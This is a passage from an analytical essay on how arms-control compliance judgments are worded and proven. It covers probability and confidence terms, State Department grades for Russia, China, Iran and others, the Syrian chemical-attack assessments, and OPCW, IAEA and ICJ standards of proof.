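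The chance of cheating depends on both the indicator's hit rate and the *base rate*, meaning how common violations are among comparable cases, so a 90 percent hit rate does not imply a 90 percent chance of cheating. The base rate is the natural starting point for the prior, and the same indicator leads to very different conclusions depending on the prior analysts use.

| Prior probability | Posterior odds | Posterior probability | Directive 203 term |
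|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 to 99 | 15.4% | Very unlikely |
| 10% | 18 to 9 | 66.7% | Likely |
| 50% | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | Very likely |

Two governments could therefore share all their intelligence and still disagree, because one trusted the accused state more to begin with. Past conduct is a reasonable basis for a prior, which may be why the State Department devotes so much of its case against Russia's biological program to Soviet history. But a government can also start with a high prior out of hostility, and outsiders cannot check for this unless the government explains its prior.

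Lowering the false alarm rate can matter more than raising the hit rate. In the 10 percent case, a perfect hit rate would raise the probability of a violation only from 67 to 69 percent, while cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 91 percent. Analysts rarely know either rate well, because there are few confirmed violations to learn from. If they think the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent, it averages 5 percent and the probability of a violation is still 67 percent. But learning the true rate would move that probability to 91 or 53 percent, so their finding is "likely, with low confidence."

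### Sources that share an origin

If analysts also see a second, independent indicator with the same hit and false alarm rates, they can multiply again. The odds of a violation rise from 2:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 97 percent. Independent means that once analysts know whether a violation occurred, seeing one indicator does not change how likely they are to see the other.

Intelligence sources often fail this test. If two agencies send reports that came from the same defector, the second report adds nothing and the probability should stay at 67 percent. Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose both indicators rely on the same supplier's records, so that when the first is a false alarm, the second also appears half the time. When the first is right, the second appears 95 percent of the time. The second likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 instead of 18, and the probability rises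 only to about 79 percent. Analysts who multiplied by 18 again would report "almost certain" when the evidence supports only "likely".

Deception can also make separate sources wrong in the same way. When new intelligence on Iran arrived in 2007, the agencies worried that it might be Iranian disinformation. If it had been, several reports might have agreed because Iran had planted the same story in all of them.

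At al-Kibar, by contrast, analysts could compare earlier photographs of the building's interior with the building itself. Syria demolished the damaged building in October 2007, exposing heavy concrete structures that matched the photographs. Forged photographs would have been unlikely to match unless the forger knew the real layout, so the match was strong evidence that the photographs were genuine.

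### What the compliance report leaves out

The State Department's compliance report gives no percentages and seldom states a confidence level. It instead uses verbs such as "assesses", which are hard to translate into a probability. Kent counted "we estimate" as a synonym for "probable", or about 75 percent, but the 2007 text box described "we assess" only as a way to introduce an analytical judgment and gave it no probability. When the United States "assesses" that Russia maintains an offensive biological program, readers cannot tell whether officials are, say, 75 or 99 percent sure, or how good the evidence is.

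Directive 203 applies to the intelligence agencies, so the department's policy officials do not have to follow it in their own report. The classified annexes may contain the likelihood terms and confidence levels that the public version omits.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the al-Kibar briefing, also left out the agencies' level of confidence. It said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but the agencies had only low confidence that it was meant for weapons.

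Governments have some reason to leave confidence levels out. A state accused on an 80 percent probability would probably talk about the other 20 percent, and a low confidence level could make an accusation look reckless. Protecting sources is a weaker reason, because officials at the 2008 briefing gave a confidence level for each of their four claims while refusing to say how they got the photographs of the reactor.

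## Choosing the grade

The State Department rarely publishes a probability, so readers have to judge how sure it is mainly from the grade it gives. It defines only two grades for binding obligations, violation and compliance concern, but its findings also use several phrases that it does not define. The table lists the wording roughly from most favorable to most serious. The fragment on warheads comes from the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the companion report for 2024. The others come from the April 2025 edition of the main report.

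| Wording | Fragment of a real finding | Case |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | "continued to be in compliance with all of its obligations" | The United States, judging itself |
| Evidence does not support a violation | "does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024" | Burma, nuclear weapons |
| Insufficient information | "does not have sufficient information to determine whether China has fulfilled" its duty | China, old biological weapons |
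| Unable to determine compliance | "unable to make a determination that the Russian Federation remained in compliance" | Russia, deployed warheads |
| Compliance concern | "continue to raise concerns regarding its compliance with Article I" | Iran, biological weapons |
| Violation | "remains in violation of its obligations under Article III" | Syria, nuclear inspections |

Other countries seldom get the top grade, because Congress asks the U.S. State Department to report problems. An exception is Azerbaijan, which the department describes as adhering to all its commitments on military openness in 2024.

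The phrases in the middle of the table differ in what they require someone to prove. The department asked whether the evidence showed a violation by Burma and whether it showed compliance by Russia on warheads, and in both cases concluded that it did not. Both conclusions would be true even if the department had no evidence, but Burma would look innocent and Russia would look suspect. It is reasonable to treat Russia more strictly here because Russia owed the United States data that would have helped answer the question, whereas Burma has not brought into force the additional inspection agreements that would require it to cooperate more fully.

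The grade also does not measure how serious a breach is. Uzbekistan's missing military data is graded as a definite failure, though its consequences are modest. A Chinese biological weapons program would be far more dangerous, but it is graded only as a concern.

The department raises some concerns without grading them. In June 2024, Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty that covers cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. The department writes that such cooperation "could implicate" Russia's own obligations under the NPT, depending on what it involves, but makes no finding against Russia under the NPT.

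### Four biological weapons entries

The entries on biological weapons offer the clearest comparison, because the department judges four countries under the same treaty in the same edition. It finds North Korea and Russia in violation and has compliance concerns about China and Iran.

| Country and grade | Main evidence cited | Missing from the public text |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea: violation | Biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s; genetic engineering skills; sprayers and poison pens that could deliver agents; no declaration since a blank one in 1990 | Any named agent, weapons laboratory, test or stockpile |
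| Russia: violation | The inherited Soviet program; closed military sites; renovation of an institute that once worked on viral weapons; misleading declarations | Any named agent that Russia now makes as a weapon; any recent weapons test |
| China: concern | Military research on marine toxins, which China's declarations omit; an offensive program until at least the late 1980s | Proof that the toxin research is for weapons; a record of what happened to the old program |
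| Iran: concern | Toxin research; work at military-linked universities on bioregulators, substances that control processes in the body; capacity to produce agents on demand | Any known order from Iran's leaders; a way to separate banned work from permitted work |

The amount of published evidence does not explain the grades. North Korea's entry mostly describes what the country could do, and many countries with a biotechnology industry could do much of the same. China's entry is more specific. In it, the U.S. State Department gives the locations of China's two old production sites, Beijing and Lingbao.

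Whether a country files its annual declarations under the convention does not explain its grade either. China has filed every year since 1989 and has the lower grade, but Russia also files annually and has the higher one. Iran and North Korea have both mostly failed to file.

The grades do match one factual judgment, whether the country has an offensive program now. The department says outright that North Korea and Russia have one. It traces China's program only up to the late 1980s, and it says that Iran intends to do offensive research, but not that it has a program.

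A violation of Article I requires both research and a purpose of making weapons that the research serves, and the two concerns each fall short on a different element. For China, the department identifies suspicious military research but does not assess that its purpose is to make weapons. For Iran, it assesses that this purpose exists but has difficulty identifying which research serves it.

China joined the convention in 1984, so a program that lasted until at least the late 1980s would have violated it for several years. The 2025 finding doesn't draw this conclusion, perhaps because the report mainly covers conduct in 2024. However, the department does make a historical finding that North Korea's nuclear program violated the NPT before 2003.

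Stronger classified evidence on North Korea and Russia would explain the grades more simply than hostility or diplomatic caution. The United States is on bad terms with all four countries, so hostility alone cannot explain why their grades differ. Diplomatic caution might explain a milder grade for China, but hardly for Iran. If the difference does come from classified evidence, readers can infer something about the annexes from the grade that they could not work out from the public evidence.

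### Iran and Burma under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The same edition describes Iran's biological work as a concern but finds Iran in violation of its duty to accept nuclear inspections. The difference has little to do with how much the United States knows about what Iran did.

The IAEA found particles of man-made uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin, two sites Iran had never declared. It also found a gap of about 30 kilograms of natural uranium in Iran's accounts of experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran answered that it had declared all its nuclear material and that no nuclear activity or storage had ever taken place at Turquzabad. The agency has not established exactly what happened, but the United States does not need to know that to find a violation. Iran has to cooperate with the investigation, and the U.S. State Department treats its failure to cooperate fully as a violation in itself.

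A plausible explanation can help an accused state without fully clearing it. Inspectors had found similar particles at a third site, Marivan. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for them, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding but kept its assessment that undeclared nuclear-related activities had taken place there.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its annual declarations are only a political commitment. When Iran leaves questions about its toxin research unanswered, its grade stays at "concern" because of the doubt. Under the NPT, failing to answer questions puts Iran in violation. A country can therefore get a worse grade under a treaty with strong inspections, even if its conduct is no worse.

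The department "assesses that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024", but for Burma it reports only a lack of evidence for a violation. Iran thus gets the firmer statement on this point, although it is much closer to being able to build a bomb than Burma is. The department also "remains concerned" about Burma's lack of transparency over its past nuclear work, yet reports no new compliance concerns.

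### The middle grades of 1984

The first report, which President Ronald Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984, used a finer scale. It called some Soviet conduct a "violation" and some a "probable" or "likely" violation, and described some of the evidence as "ambiguous". For example, it called Soviet nuclear tests a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit, on evidence it considered ambiguous. It said a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia "almost certainly" violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses.

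The finding on biological weapons had no such hedge. As Ford quotes it, the Soviet Union had "repeatedly violated" the convention.

In the 1984 wording on nuclear tests, "ambiguous" described the evidence and "likely" described the conclusion. Readers therefore had a rough version of the two measures that intelligence agencies now separate, confidence and likelihood.

It is not clear exactly when or why the department gave up the middle grades. Language close to today's was in use by January 1993, after press reports that Russia had developed a new nerve agent. Ford quotes that year's report as stating that the United States did not have "sufficient information to address the accuracy of these reports". The 1993 report also drew attention to the spread of weapons to other countries, and after a 1994 law the annual report covered many more countries and agreements. A simpler scale may have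 been easier to apply to them all, but this is a guess.

There is also a legal argument for dropping "probable violation". A state may take countermeasures only against an actual breach of a treaty, so a government that wants to use them has to claim that a breach occurred. A finding of "probable violation" lets it make most of the accusation without claiming a breach. Under the present scale, it at least has to decide whether to make that claim.

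The drawback is that "concern" now covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose analysts put the chance of a violation at 30 percent in one case, 60 percent in another and 85 percent in a third. If none were certain enough for a determination, all three could become compliance concerns, and nobody outside the government could tell them apart. In the 1984 report, the words "likely" and "probable" would have separated at least the weakest case from the others.

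Later accounts can drop those words, however. In his 2020 history, Ford writes simply that the 1984 report described Soviet "violations" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet foreign minister had long since admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, so Ford had reason to be less cautious than the original drafters, but a reader of his account would not learn that the first finding was hedged.

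### What the department writes when monitoring stops

The New START reports show one way to recover some of the detail that the middle grades once gave. When Russia stopped allowing inspections, the department kept the grade of "concern" for the warhead limit but explained how large a breach was plausible.

The department begins these reports by saying whether it can certify that Russia is complying with New START, which it does not have to do for each treaty in the main report. As a condition of approving the treaty in 2010, the Senate required this certification every year, or else a detailed discussion of any noncompliance. Starting with the report on 2022, the department wrote that it "cannot certify" Russia to be in compliance. The phrase, which is not a grade, means that the department could not vouch for Russia's compliance with the treaty as a whole, whether because Russia broke a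 rule, the United States lacked information, or both.

In Russia's case it was both. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in a journal of the American Society of International Law, reports that the United States accused Russia of two violations in January 2023. Russia had refused inspections and failed to hold a required meeting of the commission that handled treaty disputes. Russia argued that a clause on temporary exemptions allowed it to close its bases to inspection because US travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors away. The State Department answered that the clause covered specific problems at specific facilities and that Russia had named none.

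The warhead count was harder to judge. Russia's last declaration, as of September 1, 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The wording in the next three reports changed only slightly.

| Year covered | Finding on the warhead limit |
|---|---|
| 2022 | "unable to make a determination that Russia remained in compliance throughout 2022" |
| 2023 | "unable to verify" that Russia remained in compliance throughout the year |
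| 2024 | "unable to make a determination" that Russia remained in compliance throughout the year |

The department attributed the first result to Russia's closeness to the limit and to "our inability to spot-check" its declarations, as quoted by The Washington Times (2023). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* noted that this was a concern, not a determination of noncompliance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department also judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. The wording on 2023 comes from the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*.

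Russia claimed to suspend New START in February 2023 and then also stopped sending data. The U.S. State Department considered the suspension legally invalid, so it still treated each unmet obligation as a violation. For 2024, it made five findings of noncompliance: on inspections, commission meetings, notifications, twice-yearly data, and talks about sharing missile test data.

On the warheads themselves, it had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It judged that Russia was "probably close" to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It called this a "serious compliance concern".

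An invented example shows how analysts can rule out a large breach but not a small one. Suppose the limit is 1,550 warheads, the analysts' best estimate is 1,540, and their error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The chance that the true number is above the limit is then about 30 percent, while the chance that it is more than 100 above is far less than one in a million. If inspections reduced the standard deviation to 5 and the best estimate stayed the same, the chance of any excess would fall to about 2 percent.

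Inspections would not have produced an exact count either. Under the treaty, Russia told inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. They could check at most ten missiles a year this way. The department concedes that inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about 2024, but argues they would still have been uniquely valuable. The risk that inspectors would choose a falsely declared missile also discouraged false declarations.

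Russia's refusal to allow inspections was probably only weak evidence that it was hiding extra warheads. A government over the limit would want to keep inspectors out, but Russia also had a political motive, since it cited US support for Ukraine when it suspended the treaty. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Russia would refuse if it was over the limit and an 80 percent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, and a 30 percent chance of an excess would rise only to about 33 percent. The refusal had a larger effect by depriving the United States of evidence that could have lowered the probability.

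That loss mattered more as time passed. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes a 2023 State Department report, which warned that US confidence in Russia's adherence to the limits "will diminish over time". The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, written by American, German and Russian experts, also expected confidence about deployed warheads to fall without notifications and inspections.

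The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a US think tank critical of the treaty, went further and argued that satellites and other remote sensors cannot show how many warheads are on a missile, or whether Russia secretly added some after inspections stopped, "despite State Department claims". The department partly conceded the point in its 2025 report, acknowledging that remote monitoring cannot supply all the information that the treaty's measures did. The report does not explain publicly why the department can still rule out a large breach with high confidence. One possible reason is that loading hundreds of extra warheads would involve activity at many bases or submarines, which would be harder to hide than work on a few missiles.

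The department also did not determine that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security. The explanation of the breach's possible size makes this easier to understand than the words "serious compliance concern" would alone. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit in three consecutive reports, but it never detected Russia breaking out of the treaty's limits.

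### Why the wording changes

A new grade can mean that a country changed its behavior or that analysts learned more. It can also mean that officials drafted the same judgment differently or moved it out of a classified annex. The quotations that Ford collected on Russia show how hard it is to tell which of these happened.

| Edition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | In violation, because its declarations were incomplete | Maintains an offensive program, in violation of the convention |
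| 2010 | The United States cannot ascertain whether its declaration is complete | No sign that current research is for weapons, but unclear whether it eliminated the inherited program |
| 2020 | In non-compliance, because it used a nerve agent in Britain | Available information does not show that it eliminated the inherited program |

The chemical weapons finding became tougher in 2020 because of new evidence. In March 2018 Russia used a *novichok* nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain, and the department treated the attack as a sign that Russia had kept an undeclared program. No comparably visible event explains the softer wording in 2010, which replaced a claim about Russia's declaration ("incomplete") with one about what the United States knew ("unable to ascertain"). Ford writes that the reports "used different language" for a time but that the United States still could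 not certify that Russia was complying. This suggests a change in drafting more than a discovery about Russia, although he does not rule out a reassessment of the evidence.

The biological weapons finding changed abruptly in the 2021 edition, where the department wrote that Russia maintained an offensive program and was violating Articles I and II. The change might reflect new intelligence or a decision to publish an older judgment. Ford described the milder 2020 wording as the finding "at the unclassified level", so the classified version could have been tougher. A new administration had also taken office in January 2021.

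Publication decisions probably explain some earlier changes too. *New Language in the 2019 report* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) compared that year's report with the 2018 edition and listed the biological weapons entries on countries other than Russia as new. Yet the U.S. State Department says it has addressed Iran's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention every year since the 1993 report. Both statements could be true if the 2018 judgment on Iran appeared only in a classified annex. The new public entry would then be evidence of a change in what the department published, not in what Iran did.

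Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, found stronger concern about China, Iran and Russia in the 2020 report than in the 2019 edition. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2020 report came out while the Trump administration was abandoning arms control agreements. The timing is a reason to check whether policy influenced the wording, but it does not show that any particular finding was wrong. The administration might have left agreements partly because it believed other states were cheating.

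Wording can also become sharper while the grade stays the same. In the 2022 edition, as The Washington Times (2022) quotes it, China's activities had "dual-use applications". In 2025 the department wrote of "potential BW applications", meaning biological weapons, and mentioned toxin research for potential military purposes. It gave China the grade of concern both times. The detail about toxins might reflect new evidence, while the change from "dual-use" to "potential BW" could just reflect a preference for blunter language.

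The department adds to the uncertainty in its 2025 introduction, where it writes that it will assess later developments "taking into account this Administration's approach to arms control". The phrase may refer only to how the administration responds to violations. But if the administration's approach also affects how officials grade the evidence, a future change in a grade could reflect a change in US policy.

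Whenever the department changes a grade or its wording, it could remove much of this doubt by explaining in a short note whether the change came from new conduct, new evidence, a different legal reading or a decision to publish more. The intelligence agencies' own standards already call for something similar from analysts, and the note would not need to reveal the information itself.

### The case for an unresolved category

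In 2012 the Heritage Foundation called the compliance report's wording evasive. The 2010 finding on Russia's biological weapons is easy to criticize on this ground because it did not state whether Russia was violating the treaty.

But readers could still learn from the finding that the open part of the question was the fate of the old Soviet program. A forced choice between "violation" and "compliance" would have hidden that and produced predictable mistakes. Suppose a government has ten unrelated cases, each with a 60 percent chance of a violation. If it finds a violation whenever one is more likely than not, it will accuse all ten countries, and on average four of the accusations will be false. If it demands 90 percent certainty and declares everyone else compliant, it will clear all ten, including about six violators. It can avoid both errors by classifying the cases as unresolved.

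A compliance report still needs to say how likely a violation is. Heritage's complaint applies more to a report that says only "concern" than to one that says, as the 2024 New START findings did, that a large breach is very unlikely but a small one is possible. Some critics want firmer accusations, while others, such as the Federation of American Scientists, object that the accusations already lack public evidence. More precise wording would help with the first complaint but not the second, which requires more published evidence.

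Cases can also stay unresolved for decades. The department has reported questions about China's and Iran's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since 1993. Repeating the same concern every year puts little pressure on the accused state and gives officials an easy way to avoid a decision. The department partly addresses this when it says what would help, such as complete declarations from Iran or stronger inspection agreements with Burma. On China, it promises only to keep monitoring and reporting, although the obvious way to address the gap in its evidence is to request records of what happened to the two old production sites.

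## How other governments and international bodies word the same judgment

The US government sets its own standard of proof for finding a violation and doesn't publish it. Other governments are free to do the same. International bodies usually have one group establish the facts and another decide whether a state broke its obligations. The chemical attacks in Syria allow a direct comparison, because several governments and an international team judged some of the same events.

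### Britain and the United States on the 2013 Damascus attack

British analysts, like American ones, report likelihood and confidence separately. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale for likelihood in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version, called the Probability Yardstick:

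- remote chance: up to about 5 percent;
- highly unlikely: about 10 to 20 percent;
- unlikely: about 25 to 35 percent;
- realistic possibility: about 40 to just under 50 percent;
- likely or probable: about 55 to 75 percent;
- highly likely: about 80 to 90 percent;
- almost certain: about 95 percent or more.

The bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts an event at 77 percent has to round up or down. Britain uses the same three confidence levels as the United States but publishes the factors behind them: the quality of the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. A short statement explains what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise confidence.

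On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later, Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees Britain's main intelligence assessments, wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible (*Syria*, 2013). The committee had high confidence in all its judgments except the one on the government's motive. It saw "no obvious political or military trigger" for a larger attack while UN investigators were in the country.

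The committee reached its conclusion mostly by elimination. It judged that the opposition could not have carried out an attack on this scale, and that the government had already used chemical weapons at least 14 times. It also had what it described as "limited but growing" intelligence that pointed to the government. Day wrote that there were "no plausible alternative scenarios". This is hard to reconcile with "highly likely", which on today's yardstick leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance that the government was not responsible.

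The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* criticized the letter for leaving the motive unexplained and for lacking scientific evidence. The missing motive is less damaging, because motive matters most when there are several plausible culprits. The scientific evidence was missing because government scientists had not finished their tests in time for the letter. Cameron later said they had found traces of sarin, a nerve agent, on cloth and soil from the area.

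The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) stated with "high confidence" that the Syrian government carried out the chemical attack. It described high confidence as the strongest position the intelligence agencies could take "short of confirmation". It gave a likelihood only for the alternative, calling it "highly unlikely" that the opposition was responsible.

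The US assessment contained more detail than the British letter. The United States said satellites had detected rocket launches from government-held territory about 90 minutes before the first social media report of a chemical attack. It said chemical weapons personnel had been working near a site for mixing agents in the three days before the attack. It also said it had intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but it did not publish them.

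France also published an assessment, and all three governments blamed Syria. *We All Fall Down Part 1*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, compared the documents and found that the French one gave no confidence levels. The death tolls also differed. Britain judged that at least 350 people had died, while France counted at least 281 bodies in 47 videos but allowed for as many as 1,500 deaths. The United States reported 1,429 deaths without explaining how it reached that number.

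The three assessments were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Trench found that all three relied heavily on one statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients. Day also wrote that Britain had worked "in concert" with the US intelligence agencies.

### France's laboratory evidence

France published far more science after an air attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people on April 4, 2017. The French Foreign Ministry's *National evaluation* connected the attack to the Syrian government in three steps:

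1. Samples from an impact point contained sarin, hexamine, and DIMP, a by-product of one way of making sarin.
2. An unexploded grenade from an attack on the town of Saraqib in April 2013 contained the same compounds. A helicopter had dropped it, and France judged that only Syria's armed forces had helicopters.
3. French intelligence reported that a Syrian government research center had developed a process for making sarin that used hexamine as a stabilizer.

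France concluded that the same process had produced the sarin in both attacks. Another laboratory with samples could check the first step of France's argument, but the third depends on secret intelligence. The whole argument holds only if nobody else used the process or obtained sarin made with it. France said it had no information that armed groups in the area possessed sarin.

France's wording reflects this difference, since it "categorically confirms" that someone used sarin but only "assesses" that Syrian forces were responsible. France gave no likelihood for the second claim, though a French document a year later described the earlier judgment as "very likely". Crispin Blunt, who chaired the British parliament's foreign affairs committee, praised the publication and urged his own government to declassify its assessment, according to Middle East Eye's *British MP calls on UK to declassify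 Syria chemical weapons intelligence*.

The French government's later *National assessment* (2018) concerned an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018. France published it within a week, on the day it joined the United States and Britain in air strikes on Syria. French laboratories had not yet analyzed any samples, so analysts relied on images, testimony, victims' symptoms, and intelligence that Syrian officers had coordinated what appeared to be a chlorine attack.

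France wrote that a chemical attack had taken place "beyond possible doubt". It blamed the Syrian government with "a high degree of confidence" and saw no other plausible scenario. This wording was at least as strong as the 2017 language, although the physical evidence was weaker. The White House assessment of the same attack said that the United States "assesses with confidence", without specifying a level.

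### Russian accusations against the United States

Russia also judges US compliance, and some of its wording is close to Washington's. In February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had stopped counting these weapons toward the New START limits, saying they could no longer carry out nuclear missions. Russia objected that the conversions might be reversible.

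Russia was claiming that proof was missing, as the United States later did when it said it was unable to determine whether Russia was keeping to its warhead limit. Russia identified the weapons and the procedure it disputed, so the United States could answer specifically, and it replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements.

A more serious Russian charge, that the United States was running military biological programs in Ukraine, was much less successful. Russia called a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022 and published documents that it said supported its case. The United States and Ukraine answered that the Ukrainian laboratories did public health work. That November, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

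The three votes against came from the accused state and two of its allies, so the vote does not prove that the charge was false. But the ten abstentions show that Russia failed to persuade governments with less at stake. US accusations can be tested the same way, by whether they persuade such governments. Russia and the United States both act as investigator and accuser, and neither publishes a standard of proof.

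### "Reasonable grounds" for blaming Syria

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) splits these roles. Its Fact-Finding Mission determines whether chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in Syria. Since 2019 a separate Investigation and Identification Team has tried to establish who was responsible. The member states then decide whether a country has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

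In its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on residential buildings. One released chlorine that killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The team wrote that international fact-finding bodies consistently use the same standard, which requires "a sufficient and reliable body of information". The standard has no percentage attached, but it is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require.

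The team had much more evidence than France did in 2018. It reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also used satellite images, models of how the gas spread, and test drops of cylinders. Its report explains how it gathered and secured this material, though some paragraphs are redacted. Syria refused to let the team visit the sites.

France's "high degree of confidence" and the OPCW team's "reasonable grounds" cannot be ranked on one scale. France's phrase, used after a week, describes how sure its analysts were. The OPCW team investigated for two years, but "reasonable grounds" is the threshold it has to meet, and its evidence may go well beyond that. France's stronger wording therefore does not mean that the OPCW had the weaker case.

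The team also could not make a final finding that Syria had violated the convention. Its coordinator said such findings were up to the OPCW's "policy making organs". After an earlier report by the team, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

Syria said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene in Douma with dead bodies, or that an Islamist chemical weapons factory had been hit, according to the Bangkok Post. The team replied that it had pursued these scenarios but could not obtain "any concrete information supporting them". It tested the staging claim against the chemical data and examined other ways the cylinders could have reached the buildings. Syria did not recognize the team's authority, The Independent reported.

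Some critics outside government also reject the finding. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson alleges scientific flaws in the report and accuses the OPCW of a cover-up. Two former OPCW inspectors had earlier disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's work on Douma, and the organization rejected their claims. Because the team published its chemical and ballistic reasoning, critics can challenge particular steps. But disagreement over one step is not evidence of a cover-up, particularly when the finding also relies on witnesses, satellite images and samples.

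### The 2025 finding against Iran

The IAEA divides the work similarly. Its secretariat, under the director general, inspects and reports, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a country has complied with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check the country's nuclear material.

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to the Saudi Gazette. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), makes three separate findings:

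- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities constitute non-compliance.
- The agency cannot confirm that Iran has diverted none of its nuclear material to weapons.
- The director general's inability to give assurance that the program is exclusively peaceful raises questions for the UN Security Council.

The Board based these findings on a report it had requested from the director general, Rafael Grossi. He concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and that these locations were part of a structured program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran also kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018. The agency did not know where these items had gone.

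None of the three findings states that Iran diverted material or was building a bomb. The second requires only that the agency be unable to rule out diversion, and the Board cited Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement as the basis for that finding. The agreement thus puts much of the burden of proof on the inspected state. In its own compliance report, the United States reached the same conclusion about Iran's duty to cooperate.

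Iran's mission to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sent nine days before the vote, gave several replies:

- There was no evidence that Iran had diverted nuclear material to military use.
- The Board had closed the questions about Iran's past work in December 2015.
- The agency relied on forged documents from Israel, Iran's "arch enemy".
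- Sabotage was the most likely source of the uranium particles.

The first reply does not address the Board's second finding, which concerned what the agency could not verify. The second reply may be partly valid for sites the agency had examined long before, but it cannot explain items that Iran kept at Turquzabad until 2018. The objection to Israeli intelligence is more serious, because an international inspectorate loses some of its independence when a hostile government supplies its leads. But inspectors themselves detected the uranium traces, and Iran still had to account for them. Sabotage could explain the traces, and Iran said it had found signs of sabotage, but the Board judged that Iran had not given technically credible explanations.

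A factual finding can also imply a judgment about compliance. Grossi's conclusion that Iran "did not declare" certain material implies that Iran broke a duty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that he went further that year and called the agency's lack of access to Iran's enriched uranium a matter of compliance. The Board still had to vote before the agency could make a formal finding.

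### Graver charges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, openly requires stronger proof for more serious charges. In the *Corfu Channel* case, decided in 1949, Britain accused Albania of conniving with Yugoslavia to lay mines that had damaged two British warships. The court held that a charge of such exceptional gravity required a degree of certainty that Britain's evidence had not reached.

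The court nevertheless held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had exclusive control of its waters, so Britain could not easily gather direct evidence there. The court therefore let Britain rely more on inference, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

In its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it. It did not give a percentage for either standard.

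In arms control, this approach would make the most dangerous violations the hardest to prove. A secret biological weapons program would require stronger proof than a missing declaration, even though the program would probably be much better hidden. The reasoning in *Corfu Channel* partly addresses this problem, because a government that keeps investigators out could not object that the case against it was circumstantial.

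### What each arrangement gains

| Judgment | Who decides | Standard or wording | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on Damascus, 2013 | Joint Intelligence Committee | "Highly likely"; high confidence except on motive | A short letter and key judgments; no sample results |
| United States on Damascus, 2013 | US government | "High confidence" | Launch times, casualty reports and a description of an intercept |
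| France on Khan Sheikhoun, 2017 | French government | "Confirms" sarin; "assesses" who used it | Laboratory results and the reasoning from them |
| France on Douma, 2018 | French government | Attack "beyond possible doubt"; "high degree of confidence" on who was responsible | Symptoms, images and context; no samples of its own |
| Russia on US weapon conversions, 2018 | Russian Foreign Ministry | Could not confirm proper conversion | The number and type of weapons in dispute |
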